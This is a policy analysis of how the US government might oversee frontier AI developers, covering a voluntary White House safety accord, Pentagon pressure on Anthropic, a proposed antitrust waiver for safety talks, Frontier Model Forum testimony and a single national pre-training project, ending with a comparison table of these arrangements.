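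Voluntary promises can still have legal effects over time. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that they can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign them. If an Amazon model caused serious harm, for example, a court might ask why Amazon lacked controls that six other companies had promised.

The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them, CNA reported. By 31 December each company is to set up its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. The board committees will aim to meet by the end of January, which is also the deadline for minimum internal standards. The companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before they finish the standards those auditors are meant to check.

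The auditors might not measure the same things. The accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Six companies could hire six different auditors, and a customer who read all the results might not be able to tell which company had the best controls. The Forum could help by publishing a common list of questions for auditors to answer. The planned standards authority, SAFA, may not open in time to accredit the auditors.

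The accord may also compete with the Forum, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is close to the first of the Forum's three mandates. Only four of the Forum's six members signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The other two signatories, xAI and Nvidia, are not Forum members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could soon be discussing safety practice in three places, each with a different group of companies.

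The White House can bring in companies that have never joined the Forum, and companies find its invitations hard to refuse. But the Forum has a confidential exchange with agreed rules, and it does not depend on a president's continuing interest. The simplest division of work would be for the Forum to prepare technical drafts and for companies outside it to agree to them at the accord's meetings. Microsoft and Amazon would then still have a say in rules that others might apply to them.

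A president could also use an accord to ask for much more than safety checks. In an opinion article in Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed a second accord, under which each developer would use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve users. This is meant to slow the race to build AI systems that design their own successors. Thayer thinks evaluators already embedded in the labs could verify compliance without a new agency. But the first accord provides only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and a firm hired to check safety controls may not have the records to show how a company divides its computing power. Still, if developers accepted the 75 per cent minimum, the government would influence what they built while they remained separate companies.

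### Pressure on one company

The government can press much harder on a single company. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of the government's use of Anthropic's tools, and two lawsuits were still open in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

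The quarrel soon affected the government's own safety testing. Collin Burns, the testing center director whom the administration dismissed within days, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. The Washington Post reported that his ties to Anthropic had worried the White House because of the dispute. The center lost one of the few directors who had worked inside frontier labs over a disagreement unrelated to testing.

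Yet in May the same center renewed its agreement with Anthropic. One department was relying on the company's cooperation while another was trying to stop using its products. This supports the view that Washington controls the labs through separate measures, and suggests that nobody was coordinating those measures. In a national program, a single director could have settled the question of military use quickly. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with other customers, and it could then go to court.

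Besides withdrawing contracts, the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel a developer to accept one. It can also order models out of use, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer subject to such measures keeps its staff, management and models, so it can still act as a peer to the others, but it no longer fully controls who uses its models or when.

The Forum is badly placed to defend a member in this position. It has a policy against lobbying, and members with secure government contracts might gain the business that the member in trouble loses. The members also could not easily agree to refuse a particular military use, because a joint refusal to serve a customer could look like an illegal boycott under antitrust law.

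The Forum could do more about the danger that prompted an order. If the government withdraws one company's model because of something the model can do, the other developers need to know quickly whether their own models can do it too. Officials may tell them or may keep the reason secret. If the law allowed it, the affected company could warn the others through the Forum, and engineers could then test for the same ability. But a company in a dispute with the Pentagon might share less about its models' strongest abilities if it feared that a rival would pass the information on.

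### The request for an antitrust waiver

Another form of partial control would give the developers more freedom to act together. When Amodei called in September for slower AI development, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded the following week at Georgetown University, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he did not name Anthropic and described this as his personal opinion. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and that an exemption would then let established companies cooperate with less threat from new competitors.

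Ferguson's objection is strongest against an agreement on the pace of development. If three leading labs could lawfully postpone their next models together, each would face less pressure from the other two, and strict rules might keep a fourth from catching up. The objection is much weaker against a shared warning about a jailbreak, since a start-up loses nothing when Google repairs its safeguards. The objection would also be somewhat weaker if smaller developers could join the permitted talks.

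The companies disagree about whether they need permission. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the companies did not need a waiver to do so. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that an industry standards body would have to form without relying on the government to lead it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows some cooperation against catastrophic risks. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to coordinate, which vary in legal protection and official oversight.

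Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because existing law treats talks about hazards more leniently than an agreement to slow down. The request had apparently grown by early October, when Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for keeping competitors out, so the administration's view was close to Ferguson's. Thayer, too, thought the White House accord should end the request.

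Asking for a waiver also carries a legal risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that consumers suing four AI developers over an alleged slowdown agreement built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

A refusal would create a problem for a government that wants both competition and caution, because separate labs still couldn't agree on a common pause without legal risk, while a merged program could pause all its models without asking anyone. The government could avoid this problem by ordering a pause itself, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Otherwise, the most worried officials may see a merger as the only practical way to slow every lab at once.

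A government waiver's effect on the Forum would depend on its terms. A waiver limited to dangerous capabilities would lower the legal risk of the Forum's information exchange where that risk is now highest. Officials might insist on attending the meetings or approving the agenda. They could reasonably ask for a record that the antitrust agencies could read, and for an expiry date on the waiver. The Forum could host talks on those terms, but some members might speak less freely with a regulator in the room.

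### What the Forum has asked for

The Forum's requests to the government are modest. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, presented them to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*. He declined to argue for particular policies but made his preferences fairly clear.

Meserole wanted officials to strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Besides the Forum's exchange, many developers have their own channels to the Commerce Department's testing center, and older organisations share warnings within industries such as energy and health care. He also argued that the channels should favour a few useful warnings over a large volume of technical data.

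He also asked for clearer rules on what security information companies can exchange under antitrust law and export controls, particularly about rivals who copy their models. He wanted similar clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had voluntarily given the government. All of these changes would make it safer for the Forum's members to share information, and none would require them to. The requests are sensible, but they are also what one would expect from a body funded by its members.

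Meserole's account of recent progress bears more directly on a merger. He argued that the hacking skills of models such as Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a set of software engineering tasks would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93 per cent. Software engineering tasks measure hacking skill only indirectly, but he also cited flaws that AI had found. An AI agent found and repaired one in a widely used database in 2024, and university researchers using ordinary commercial models found 15 previously unknown flaws in 2025. Google's agent found about 20 more that summer.

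If he is right, officials were surprised because nobody had explained the trend to them in time. The Cairo Review lists several events that could bring nationalization closer, including a capability jump that regulators discover too late. The Forum could make such a surprise less likely by giving officials regular, plain forecasts of what the next models will probably do. This would help the government prepare and would also serve the members' interest in staying independent.

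Washington has mostly built new channels since Meserole testified. Within four months, it introduced the August framework, the accord with its own meetings, and the Super Intelligence Force under Trump's intelligence director. Each may be useful, but a company with an urgent warning now has to choose among more offices. The Forum could reduce the confusion by agreeing with officials on a single form and a list of who should receive each kind of warning.

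### One training project with several sellers

Of the arrangements that keep several companies in business, Forethought's compromise centralizes the most control. A single project would do the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and would test the result for catastrophic dangers. It could adapt its models only to help with pre-training and testing. More than five private companies would do the rest, including adapting and selling the models and testing each product for safety.

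The project could do nothing else, so it could not sell to the public, charge customers monopoly prices or favour its own products. Without monopoly profits, it would also have less money for political influence. Because nobody else in the country could scale up pre-training, no domestic rival could gain an advantage by skipping safety tests. The project might still race foreign developers, and it is uncertain whether anyone could hold it to such narrow limits once it controlled the strongest models.

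The companies that sold the model would help enforce one of those limits. If the project began to offer its own products, it would take their customers, so the companies would have a strong reason to complain. They would have less reason to complain about a safety fault that also made the model more useful.

If the project supplied six companies, they would form 15 pairs that could share warnings, as many as the Forum's members form today. Each company would also have a link to the project, and all 21 links would concern a single family of models. A flaw from pre-training would reach every product in the country, and the companies' own tests might miss it if they all relied on the project's advice about where to look. But six teams would study the same model with deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025, and they would probably understand it better than rivals understand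 one another's models now.

Partial control would suit the Forum fairly well at first. The companies would still compete, so they would need a neutral place to compare failures, and antitrust law would still limit what they could discuss. When several companies found the same fault, the Forum could present it to the project as a shared complaint without revealing who had found it first. This anonymity would help protect them from retaliation, since every company would depend on the project for its next model. The law creating the project should also forbid the project from cutting off a company for reporting a danger.

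Expertise in pre-training would be harder to preserve, because engineers who specialised in it would have to join the project or find other work. After a few years, the companies might be very good at adapting models but no longer able to judge how the project trained them. The weapons laboratories had a similar difficulty when formal design competition between them faded. The companies would still have managers and experts independent of the project, but no models they had built from the beginning. Outside evaluators with a right to inspect the training would have to judge it instead.

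### The arrangements compared

A waiver would combine easily with voluntary testing, and the government could pressure a single company under any of these arrangements. The last column of the table gives the most useful work left for a body like the Forum.

| Arrangement | Separate developers | Who convenes them | Secrecy | Work left for a safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and the accord | All of today's developers | The White House and the Commerce Department, alongside the Forum | Unpublished review rules, and some classified tests | Exchanging warnings between companies, common questions for auditors, public guidance |
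| Pressure through contracts and orders | All, though one may lose government work or have to withdraw a model | Nobody, since officials deal with each company alone | Officials may withhold the reasons for an order | Helping other developers check for the same danger |
| Antitrust waiver | All, but able to coordinate on the subjects it covers | The companies or the Forum, perhaps with officials present | Confidential talks, perhaps with a record for the antitrust agencies | Hosting the talks, keeping the record and admitting smaller developers |
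| One training project | One developer that trains models, and more than five companies that adapt them | The project, as everyone's supplier | Training methods probably classified, with finished models open to the companies | Pooling the companies' findings, pressing for repairs and writing rules for use |
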